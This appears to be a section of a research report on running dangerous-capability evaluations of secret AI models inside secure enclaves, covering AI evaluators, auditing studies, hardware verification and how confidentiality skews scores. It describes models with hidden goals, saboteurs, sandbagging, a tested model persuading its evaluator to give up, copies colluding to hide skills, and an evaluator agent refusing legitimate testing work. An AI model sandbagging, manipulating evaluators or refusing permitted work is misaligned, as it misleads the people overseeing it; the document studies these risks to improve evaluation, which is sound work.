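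## An AI evaluator inside the enclave

In the open-ended tests described so far, a person outside has to read what the model did before deciding what to try next, so text has to leave the enclave. Alternatively, an AI system that both sides accept could run inside the enclave with the secret model, question it, read the full transcripts and adapt its approach. It would then release only the kind of result both sides had agreed on beforehand.

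### A model as the trusted third party

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind propose using a capable model as a go-between for people who don't trust each other. They call this a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the model's inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to check that a business isn't storing passwords unencrypted. The model reads the company's code and is prompted to say whether customers' data is at risk. It can output only "YES" or "NO". An ordinary program would struggle with this because nobody can list every bad way to store a password.

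The environment has to meet three conditions:

- Statelessness. The model retains nothing from one use to the next, so it can't leak one party's secrets later.
- Controlled information flow. Data can enter and leave only by routes that the parties have fixed, and each party can verify the model, the prompt and the limits.
- A trustworthy and capable model. Both sides accept that it can do the task well enough and behaves as they expect.

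An enclave can run approved code that resets the model after each session and filters its output. This helps with statelessness and information flow, but it doesn't ensure that the model's judgement is good. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are heuristic and weaker than cryptographic ones, partly because a plain-language request doesn't define an exact calculation.

They also found that Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model of the time, could not reliably do a fairly simple task, which was to check whether the points of a graph were coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. It did better at writing a program to do the check. Models have improved greatly since then, but it still seems wise to use a program for any check that a program can do.

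Statelessness is a minor drawback for elicitation, because the evaluator can't draw on experience with earlier models as a human tester would. Carrying notes from one developer's enclave to another's would be egress. The evaluator can still remember everything within a session, which is enough for the search itself.

The same idea could help with hidden code. In the Google test, AVERI had to accept software it could not inspect. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could read private code during attestation and check it against the user's concerns. They call this a soft guarantee because the model might miss something, but it would have given the Google test some inspection rather than none.

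### Auditor-in-a-box

Auditor-in-a-box, a prototype from July 2026, implements some of this. It runs open-weight models in one of Tinfoil's enclaves. The two parties write a plan and both sign it. Each step of the plan is either Python code or instructions to a named model. In the worked example, a user uploads a batch of chat messages, and an AI lab may ask only what share of them is about work.

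1. A model compares the lab's question with the agreed policy. If the question is out of scope, nothing else runs.
2. A model sorts the messages into work and personal.
3. A Python program searches the result for personal information and enforces a minimum group size of three.
4. The enclave checks the result against the policy again, and the lab receives the totals.

Ordinary code can control the output, so the parties can limit it to a single bit. Each run then leaks at most one bit, even if one side has completely subverted the model inside. But thirty runs can pick out one item from about a billion (2³⁰) if a party chooses each yes-or-no question based on the last answer. A plan therefore has to limit the number of runs as well as the size of each answer.

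The prototype also has an appeals process for false alarms. The accused party can correct an error in the data, such as a typo that set off the alarm, or propose another question whose answer would clear it. For example, a suspicious reference to a public figure might turn out to be the internal name of a product. The enclave judges the appeal, and a public log records failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the log would show if a party kept trying to get past the auditor. Because appeals can correct false alarms, the parties can make the auditor over-sensitive.

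In a capability test, appeals would address mistaken findings that a model is dangerous, but not mistaken findings that it is safe. A developer has every reason to contest a finding of danger but no reason to contest a finding of safety. The outside party might want to contest a finding of safety but would know too little about the run to do so.

The design also covers logs that a company wants to keep but has promised not to read. The enclave creates a pair of keys and publishes the encryption key. The company encrypts each conversation with that key and stores copies it can't open. Only the same approved software on the same chip can recover the decryption key, and that software answers only questions within the scope that both sides signed.

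This could preserve transcripts like those used to investigate the 2026 incidents, but a scope agreed before an incident might not cover the question investigators later need to answer. The parties would also need a procedure for software updates, because a new version has a different fingerprint and couldn't open the old logs.

So far auditor-in-a-box only demonstrates that the steps can run from start to finish. It isn't secure, because anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. Plans and data may vanish when the enclave restarts, and no hostile party has tried to break the protections. It also only classifies existing data. It does not query a second model or try to raise that model's score.

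To elicit capabilities, the plan would have to describe a search instead of a fixed list of steps. It might tell the evaluator to find the hardest hacking exercise the secret model can solve, using any prompt, approved fine-tuning settings and up to 2,000 attempts. If the exercises had five difficulty levels, the final result would contain only about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5). Both sides would approve the search procedure once, so the evaluator could run hundreds of experiments without further review.

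### How good automated testers are

No one seems to have published a test of an AI evaluator searching for a secret model's capabilities inside an enclave. Researchers have tested automated evaluators outside enclaves, but mostly on how well they find hidden behaviour or security flaws.

In March 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* described a game in which four teams of researchers at Anthropic examined a model that had learned a hidden goal, which was to do whatever it predicted the automated graders used in training would rate highly. In July, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave AI agents the same game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a light version of Anthropic's usual audit could distinguish three models trained to sabotage the company from two harmless ones. *Auditors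 Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) compared how well AI models and AI-assisted people identified 33 acts of sabotage. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack other models by having it compete against defender models that were also being trained (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

| Task | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find one model's hidden goal | 13% of single investigations, 42% when many agents pooled their findings | 3 of 4 teams |
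| Pick out three saboteurs from five models | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3, working with the AI auditor |
| Identify sabotage in research transcripts | 37.1% (Claude Fable 5.1), 32.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 21.9%, with AI help |
| Attack models in OpenAI's scenarios | 84% | 13% |

The AI results look better in the more recent tests, but the tasks differ, and the lead in the transcript test could be chance. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's automated system found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours. Like OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red, this is a company's account of its own tool. Still, AI testers seem to do best when they quickly learn whether an attack has worked, and much worse when they have to notice something suspicious in a long record. That is encouraging for hacking exercises, where a program can immediately show the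 evaluator whether an attempt succeeded.

Human evaluators don't set a very high standard either. Taylor and colleagues report that in the AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the human blue team classified one of the five models correctly before it could fine-tune them, and two afterwards.

The most detailed evidence comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which tested 56 models trained to have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which an auxiliary model wrote many different openings and the tested model continued them as plain text outside the chat format. On the hardest group of models,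 the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

Agents often failed to use effective tools. In two-thirds of runs, agents that could use plain-text continuation without the auxiliary model's help never tried it. Other tools misled them. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, the agents followed these false leads, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Access to a secret model's activations, as in the Pour Demain design, might therefore not help an evaluator unless someone had first built usable tools for working with them. They could do most of that work on an open model before the sealed run.

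The choice of which results to release from the enclave also matters. Treutlein and colleagues found that the automated auditor almost always flagged sabotage correctly in its summaries of individual transcripts. For two of the three saboteurs, however, this evidence was lost in the overall report and the average scores, because even the harmless models misbehaved in other ways. A researcher identified all five models within two hours, largely by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, which nobody could read in a sealed run.

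An average can hide rare events. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08. Instead of an average, an approved program could release the number of serious cases that a second model confirms after rereading the highest-scoring transcripts. In a capability test, the program could release the tested model's best result and how often the model achieved it.

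The evaluator's failures can also look like weakness in the tested model. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, a developer describes an agent that sometimes refused legitimate testing work because its underlying model interpreted the goal as harmful. A sealed evaluator would need to be a version without refusals too, and the program should report any refusals separately.

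An AI evaluator would also need a lot of computing power. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, while investigating the Hugging Face attack, had OpenAI raise its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. An evaluator reading agent transcripts on that scale would need a large protected cluster in addition to the machines running the tested model.

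### Practising against an open evaluator

An evaluator with open weights would let both sides inspect it, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can also study an open model offline. A developer could run thousands of practice audits on its own model, learn how the evaluator usually begins, and train the model to do badly when it sees those openings. The outside party could also search for an input that makes the evaluator reveal secrets, although a strict output limit would leave little to gain.

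The developers of auditor-in-a-box suggest approving several evaluators and letting the enclave choose one at random. A trick that works on only one of five evaluators would then succeed 20% of the time. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) provides some evidence that evaluators are interchangeable. Auditors from three model families checked 40 runs by AI agents for cheating, and the researchers found no sign that the verdict depended on which auditor they used. But the families may agree because they share blind spots, in which case a trick that fooled one might fool them all.

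It may be better to let the evaluator stay secret. The owner mainly needs to know that the model's weights won't leak, and the fixed code around the evaluator can limit leaks whatever the evaluator does. So the outside party could bring a private model, or an open one with private instructions and test questions, and the owner would approve only the code that confines the evaluator. This would give the owner less protection against a biased verdict, so the plan could require any finding of danger to rest on something a program can check, such as a hidden string recovered from a practice server.

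### When the tested model influences the evaluator

The evaluator has to read what the tested model writes, including text meant to influence the evaluator. After a failed attempt, for example, the model might claim that the tools are broken and that further tests would be pointless. Auditor-in-a-box argues that such manipulation seldom works on the first try, but a long capability test would give the model thousands of tries.

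Keeping the jobs separate would help. If a program decides whether an exercise has been solved, the tested model can't pass by persuading the evaluator. It could still persuade the evaluator to give up early, so the approved program should enforce a minimum effort. Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar by prompting their agent to continue until it had written 25,000 tokens. Written answers about biology are harder to protect because a model has to grade them. The outside party could mix in answers of known quality, and the enclave could declare the run invalid if the grader misgraded too many of them.

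### When the evaluator is the weaker model

An evaluator that both sides can inspect will often be weaker than an unreleased model from a leading developer. This hardly matters for some tests. Checking that someone has broken into a server is much easier than breaking in, and human testers already examine models with greater knowledge of biology than their own. An evaluator can also make up for some of its weakness by trying thousands of prompts.

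The evaluator's ability matters more when it has to teach by example, since weak demonstrations often failed to unlock the password-locked models fully. Human experts could write a few strong demonstrations in advance and send them into the enclave encrypted. The parties could also use a second copy of the secret model as the evaluator. The copy would be capable enough but harder to trust, since a model inclined to hide its skills might help its copy do the same.

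If a weak evaluator gets the secret model to break into a hardened network, the model is at least that capable. The evaluator's failures are poor evidence of safety, particularly since even the best models in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* missed most of the sabotage. The enclave should therefore release a measure of the evaluator's effort and its results on an open model with a known hidden ability.

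### Tests between rival states

An AI evaluator would be most useful where people can't do the evaluation. Two rival governments might each want assurance that the other isn't training a dangerous model, but neither would send its specialists into the other's laboratories or share transcripts that revealed what it knew about weapons.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the checks into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. States could configure the devices to run capability tests at regular intervals during training and to stop the training if a model passed an agreed threshold. The tests could keep each side's information private from the other. Petrie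 and colleagues suggest that where a program couldn't do the checking, an AI agent might eventually do it on the other state's behalf, reading detailed records and passing on only its conclusion.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe a related use, in which chips would certify to a commercial or geopolitical competitor that a developer had run certain safety evaluations. They point out that a developer might cheat by tampering with the measurements or by spreading its work over several data centres so that no verifier saw all of it. Petrie and colleagues expect their devices to take several years to develop. To trust these devices, states would have to review open designs, take sample chips apart and monitor the factories.

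Even perfect hardware would establish only that the agreed tests took place, and it is doubtful that those tests would elicit the model's capabilities adequately. A partly trained model may not yet follow instructions or use tools well, so its score is weak evidence of what it could do after more training. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the AI Security Institute, makes the more general point that nobody can tell from a pass rate alone how many more tasks a model would solve with better engineering.

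Regular tests would probably also have to be short. If a 90-day training run stopped for six hours each week, thirteen tests would take 78 hours, or 3.6% of the run. But six hours would usually have been too short for GPT-6.2 Astra to break into the institute's Zero Energy network. Training could continue while a copy of the model was tested for longer elsewhere, but this would require more protected chips and any warning would come later.

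A state that wants to keep training also has a motive to make its model underperform. Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that withstand this is a very difficult open problem. The chips might be able to verify that the model had not been trained to underperform, but this would be hard to do without exposing the rest of the training.

The sandbagging game is a fairly good model of this situation, because its red team trained models to fool evaluators. Its outcome suggests that the devices should fine-tune a copy of the model on a correct demonstration before each test. For a weapons skill, however, one state would have to send a correct demonstration of weapons work, encrypted, to a machine on its rival's territory. Governments might accept this for some hacking tasks, but probably not for biological weapons.

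The states could compensate for weak elicitation by setting a lower threshold. If they considered a score of 50% dangerous, and experiments on open models suggested that the best elicitation adds 30 percentage points, the devices would stop training at 20%. This would halt some harmless projects, and the states would have to update the margin regularly as elicitation improved. A state whose training had been stopped would also want an appeal, perhaps a second test by another evaluator chosen at random, since it couldn't read the transcript of the test that its model failed.

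Testing finished models on a few shared machines seems a more realistic way to start. Petrie and colleagues note that even a small, prototype supply of internationally verifiable computing could support evaluations. Two states could inspect one cluster together, load a model from each side and give the AI evaluator weeks to test them, enough time for fine-tuning and long agent runs. The cluster couldn't stop either state from training models, and each state would still have to prove that the model it loaded was the one it actually used.

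## How confidentiality changes the measured result

Confidentiality can change a test's result even when the enclave works perfectly. Most of the changes lower the score, which makes the model look safer in a dangerous-capability test. The size of the effect depends on the kind of test and what the evaluator can see.

| Kind of test | Run in an enclave so far? | What has to leave | What the evaluator loses |
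|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | Yes, with GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One score, or the answers if people grade them | If only a score leaves, the chance to notice a faulty grader |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, with open models such as Kimi K2 Thinking; no known case with a closed model | Scores before and after training, some training signals | Free choice of settings, full error messages |
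| Reading and steering internals | Yes, in a speed test with the open model GLM-5.1 | Probe scores or a ranking of prompts | Raw activations for checking what a probe detects |
| Tool-using agent | No known case | A score and probably parts of the transcripts | Live internet access, full transcripts, reruns from any point |
| Human red-teaming | Private chat services exist; no known capability test of a closed model | Every reply a tester reads | The developer's help with faults |
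| Uplift trial | No known case | Replies to participants, success rates | Ordinary participants and working conditions |
| AI evaluator | A prototype sorted chat messages with open models; no known capability search | As little as one bit | Human judgement of the transcripts |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the only closed model in the table, and its evaluators used fixed prompts. Nobody seems to have compared scores from the same elicitation campaign run inside and outside an enclave. For now, estimates of confidentiality's effect must rely on simple arithmetic and on ordinary tests that went wrong in similar ways.

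### How a score can fall

Approvals take time, so an evaluator with a fixed period of access will try fewer prompts, tools and training settings and repeat each less often. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce false negatives, which are dangerous capabilities that a test fails to detect.

Code written against mock assets can also lower the score by counting correct answers as failures. The real model might put its answer after a long explanation when the grader checks only the first line, or it might punctuate a tool call slightly differently than the code expects. If this happened to one in ten correct answers, a true score of 40 would become 36.

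Some errors in measured results come from the testing software. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2026) reports an error in EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used public testing program. Only about 70% of the reference solutions supplied with a set of mathematics problems passed when graded. All of them passed after the researchers worked with the program's developers to fix the error. Attestation would not have revealed it, but evaluators can catch such errors before a sealed run by grading their own reference answers, which doesn't require the secret model.

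Errors that appear only with the real model are harder to catch without transcripts. Charnock and colleagues note that full transcripts can show whether a poor result reflects a limit of the model or inadequate testing. Transcripts can also expose cheating that inflated a score.

### Ninety hours of approvals

The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2 gives a rough idea of what separate approvals would cost. Without the machine time that Trask and colleagues recorded, the two organisations needed 26 minutes and 52 seconds to prepare and agree on one run. At that pace, 200 separately approved runs would take:

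200 × 26 min 52 s = 322,400 s ≈ 90 hours

That is about eleven eight-hour days, or more than half of the EU code's 20 working days, although 200 such runs would take only about four hours of machine time. Two hundred runs is a reasonable number, since ten prompts, five sets of tools and four training settings make 200 combinations.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Real secrets would make the first approval slower than in the rehearsal. Later approvals might be faster, because reviewers would only need to check what had changed.

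An evaluator who can't spare 90 hours will test fewer set-ups. To see what this might do to the result, suppose that a model's possible set-ups score 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the scores are normally distributed. The expected best score among n set-ups is

40 + 5 · eₙ

where eₙ is the expected largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For five draws it is about 1.163, and for fifty about 2.249. So the expected best of 5 set-ups is about 45.8, and the expected best of 50 is about 51.2.

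An evaluator with time for only five set-ups would report a score 5.4 points lower, on average, than one who tried 50 on the same model. If the developer had set its danger threshold at 50 points, that difference could decide whether the model passed. Further attempts add less and less, and going from 50 set-ups to 200 would raise the expected best score only to about 53.7. A sealed test that allows a few dozen set-ups would therefore get most of the benefit.

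### Why the best set-up needs fresh questions

Some of those extra points may be luck. Suppose the test has 100 questions and the model has a 40% chance of answering each one correctly, whatever the set-up. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9 points. Fifty equally good set-ups would differ almost as much as those in the example, and the best would still score about 51. On new questions, its expected score would be 40.

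If half the variance came from real differences between set-ups and half from luck, the top-scoring set-up's expected score on new questions would be about 45.6. The evaluator can't tell from the first set of scores which of these situations applies, so they have to retest that set-up.

Repeating the same questions would remove some of the luck, but the winning set-up may also happen to suit those questions. For example, its prompt might include an instruction to look for a programming mistake that appears in several of them. The evaluator should therefore choose the set-up on one group of questions and report its score on another. This requires more secret questions, but a sealed program can do both steps in one approved run. The attestation would then help outsiders confirm that the second group was not used to choose the set-up, which they would normally have to take on trust.

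When an attacker needs only one success, the better measure is still the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts, and the evaluator should estimate this chance on new tasks too.

Developers can benefit from the same kind of selection. Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and others that a leading AI lab tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site, then published the one with the top score. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the top score would still be about two standard deviations above the average. A public log of sealed runs, like the one Schnabl and colleagues propose, could show how many versions a developer had tested, as long as the developer couldn't run the same test elsewhere.

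### The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

A test can contain serious errors even after careful preparation. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model gets a problem description and the existing code, and hidden tests check its solution. Before OpenAI published the set in August 2024, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark to remove unfair ones. Three people checked each problem.

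Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 remaining problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so working solutions could fail with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One such problem came from a software change that fixed three faults, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other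 two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 82 problems with flawed tests make up 16.4% of the full set, so a model that solved every other problem might score only about 84%, unless it guessed or remembered what the flawed tests required. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so the models had little room left to improve on the fair problems. Someone who received only the total score from a sealed run might have concluded that the model still failed at nearly a fifth of realistic programming work.

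OpenAI knew where to look because it had the results for each problem. An evaluator with a sealed test could do much of the same work while letting very little data out of the enclave. For 500 problems with 64 attempts at each, a list of how often the model solved each one takes up less than 400 bytes. The evaluator already owns the problems and the grading tests, so its engineers could inspect the problems with the lowest success rates without seeing any of the model's answers. Releasing results for each question seems a reasonable minimum for a sealed test.

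Those results would not show everything. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's later release notes. Without that reasoning, the solution would have looked like skill. The two sides could agree beforehand to release full answers for a few problems with surprising results, including successes.

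### What secrecy protects

A model whose training data included a test may have memorized the answers, which is called contamination. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified for contamination by using GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce exact wording or code from some of the problems and solutions. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of one fix, including line numbers, after receiving only the problem's identifier.

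Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in a controlled experiment. They trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At about 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum.

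The models had memorised the solutions rather than learned mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. Scores also fell when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, and those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of about two. A sealed program could use both checks by adding reworded questions and running the test at two temperatures.

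The experiment does not establish ten copies as a safe limit for large models, because its models were tiny by current standards and larger ones gained more from the same number of copies. Even one copy made most of the models noticeably better at predicting the text of the solutions. But further training on new text weakened the effect. An accidental leak from one test session might add only a few copies to a huge training set, so it could do less damage than evaluators fear. Deliberate training on the questions would be much more harmful.

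Keeping a dangerous-capability test secret makes both high and low scores more believable. If test questions accidentally leak into the training data, the model usually looks more dangerous than it is, which gives the developer a reason to dismiss a real warning as memorisation. A developer who knew the questions could also push the score down, and Petrie and colleagues argue that secrecy is particularly important for preventing a developer from training its model to underperform on specific tasks.

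An enclave can't protect questions that are already public, and it does little to protect questions that the evaluator also sends to another company through an ordinary API. To get the full benefit, an evaluator would have to keep the questions sealed when testing every closed model.

### Access that a developer might otherwise refuse

An enclave may also let an evaluator use stronger methods. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes developers restricting access because of security concerns and evaluators lacking the information they need. The report, published by the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates permission to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, as the riskiest kind of access. To guard against model theft, it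 suggests controls that include enclaves, staff screening and session logs. The risk ratings are mostly expert judgement because there are few public incidents to learn from.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* states that developers will not give outsiders access to a model's internal computations, because doing so could expose trade secrets. If that is right, comparing a sealed test of the internals with an unrestricted one would be unfair, because no developer would allow the unrestricted test.

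In the earlier example, suppose an evaluator can test either 50 set-ups through an ordinary API without fine-tuning, or 5 set-ups in an enclave with fine-tuning. The expected best score through the API is 51.2. In the enclave, it is 55.8 if fine-tuning adds 10 points to every set-up, but 48.8 if it adds only 3. Fine-tuning would have to add more than 5.4 points to make up for testing fewer set-ups.

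For models that hide their abilities, the gain from fine-tuning can be much larger than that, as the UK institute found in its auditing game. But there is still little evidence that using enclaves leads developers to allow fine-tuning, since the evaluators in the Google test received only text.

### Approving many runs at once

Approving 200 runs takes 90 hours if both sides review each run separately. If they instead spent one eight-hour day approving a class of programs, they would save more than 80 hours.

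The class would need clear limits. For example, the evaluator could change the prompts, the number of attempts and which approved tools to use, and could pick from a menu of training settings. The model server and the format of the results would stay fixed. The program would also limit total output. If each run returned one pass or fail result for each of 500 questions, 200 runs would release at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes.

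Reviewing a class of programs is harder than reviewing a single program, because the owner has to imagine the most harmful thing any permitted combination could do. *Auditor in a box*, which describes the prototype that sorted chat messages, suggests building tools that let both parties see how a proposed plan would behave on different data before they sign it. Such tools would help, although neither side could try every combination.

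The class should also allow corrections to the grader, since the SWE-bench audit found many mistakes there. To prevent an evaluator from adjusting the grader until it produces the result they want, the program could report scores from both the original and corrected versions. Approving a class of programs seems the best way to recover lost attempts, but it doesn't give the evaluator any more information about why an attempt failed.

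### Practising on an open model

An evaluator can develop its methods on a downloaded open-weight model without time limits or outside reviewers, while its secret questions stay on its own machines. The evaluator should have fixed most ordinary bugs and discarded the worst ideas before the sealed run starts.

How much this helps depends on whether a scaffold that works well with one model also works well with another. No published study seems to measure this directly. Charnock and colleagues say that a scaffold can significantly change performance while the model stays the same, but this doesn't establish that the same scaffold would help a different model. Indirect evidence is not very encouraging. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the model often failed at hacking because of particular habits, such as wasting time on slow commands. A scaffold that corrects those habits might do nothing for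 a model that doesn't have them.

Practice could still be worthwhile if the transfer is only moderate. Suppose the evaluator tries the 50 set-ups from the earlier example on an open model, and scores on the open and secret models have a correlation of 0.5. Ignoring luck in the scores, running the open model's best set-up once on the secret model would give an expected score of about 45.6, almost as good as trying five random set-ups there. Running the open model's best five set-ups on the secret model would give about 49, which recovers more than half of the 5.4 points lost by having only five sealed runs.

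The correlation of 0.5 is invented, but researchers could measure the real figure without an enclave or a closed model. They could tune a scaffold on one open model, run it unchanged on a second, and compare its score with that of a scaffold tuned on the second model. If the second model scored 30 with a basic scaffold, 42 with the transferred one and 50 with its own, 60% of the improvement would have transferred. They would need to repeat this with many pairs of models, including some in which the second is much more capable, because a secret model will often be stronger than the open one used for practice.

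### Adding a safety margin

If a sealed test is likely to underestimate a model, the developer can set a lower score as the threshold for acting. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend that thresholds include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. They assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them, which leaves no number to subtract a margin from.

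Where a numerical threshold exists, an experiment could help set the margin. Two equally skilled teams could test the same set of open models for the same length of time, one under the restrictions of a sealed test and the other without them. If the unrestricted team scored 8 points higher on average, the margin would need to be at least 8 points, and probably more, because an attacker might have more time or better tools than either team.

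Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolds can increase the risk from a model that hasn't changed. A sealed result should therefore also have an expiry date, or at least a list of developments that would require a new test.

A serious fault can change a score by more than any reasonable margin. If a broken tool reduces a model's score from 60 to 0, a margin of 8 points will not reveal the danger. To detect such faults, the two sides could run an open model with a known score through the same sealed program. If it normally scores 55 but scores 30 in this test, they should discard the result and find the fault. This check would miss faults that affect only the secret model, so someone may also need to read what that model wrote.

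### Clean rooms and vetted staff

Companies considering a merger have a similar problem, since they need to examine each other's secrets before they know whether the deal will go ahead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends borrowing two of these companies' methods. A clean room is an isolated physical or digital environment for analysing sensitive information. A clean team is a group of people who may see that information but have no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Auditors could also use monitored devices or work at the developer's offices, with contracts and professional penalties to discourage leaks.

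McCann-Sayles and Verma also call their enclave a "verifiable clean room", but its protection comes from controlling what the software can do. In the older kind of clean room, people can read sensitive material, and the controls apply to what they take away.

An enclave and a guarded reading room would work well together. The enclave would hold the weights and run the model, and a few vetted evaluators would read the full transcripts on terminals in the room. They could notice a broken tool within minutes, change the prompt and try again. Only their conclusions and agreed extracts would leave the room. This would restore much of the normal elicitation process, including access to the transcripts, which faster approvals and practice on open models can't provide.

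The evaluator's secrets would still need protection. If the developer owns the room, a camera behind the tester could reveal the questions as easily as a server log. Brundage and colleagues say that secure environments should also prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests. This probably means using an independent host, with security staff who can check for theft without passing on the test's contents.

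Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could carry unwritten knowledge from one to another. Clean-team members might therefore have to wait before working with a competitor. This would be a serious restriction in a field with few experts, especially for tests that require knowledge of both AI and dangerous biology.

Good access would also be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit of a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that a deeper one of several months might cost $1 million or more. They say the basic audit can't detect capabilities that require sophisticated elicitation. A cheap sealed test with a small team and a short deadline would have the same weakness, however secure its hardware.

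Vetted staff don't have to be present for every test. *Auditor in a box* suggests that an independent evaluator with inside access could first decide which questions to ask, then turn them into automatic checks that run in an enclave and release perhaps one bit a week. The evaluator would return periodically to confirm that the checks were still connected to the company's real systems and to look for new questions. For capability tests, a clean team could spend several weeks finding the best set-up for a model, and an enclave could then repeat the test on each minor update. A major new model would need another visit from the clean team, because the old set-up might not show its full capability.
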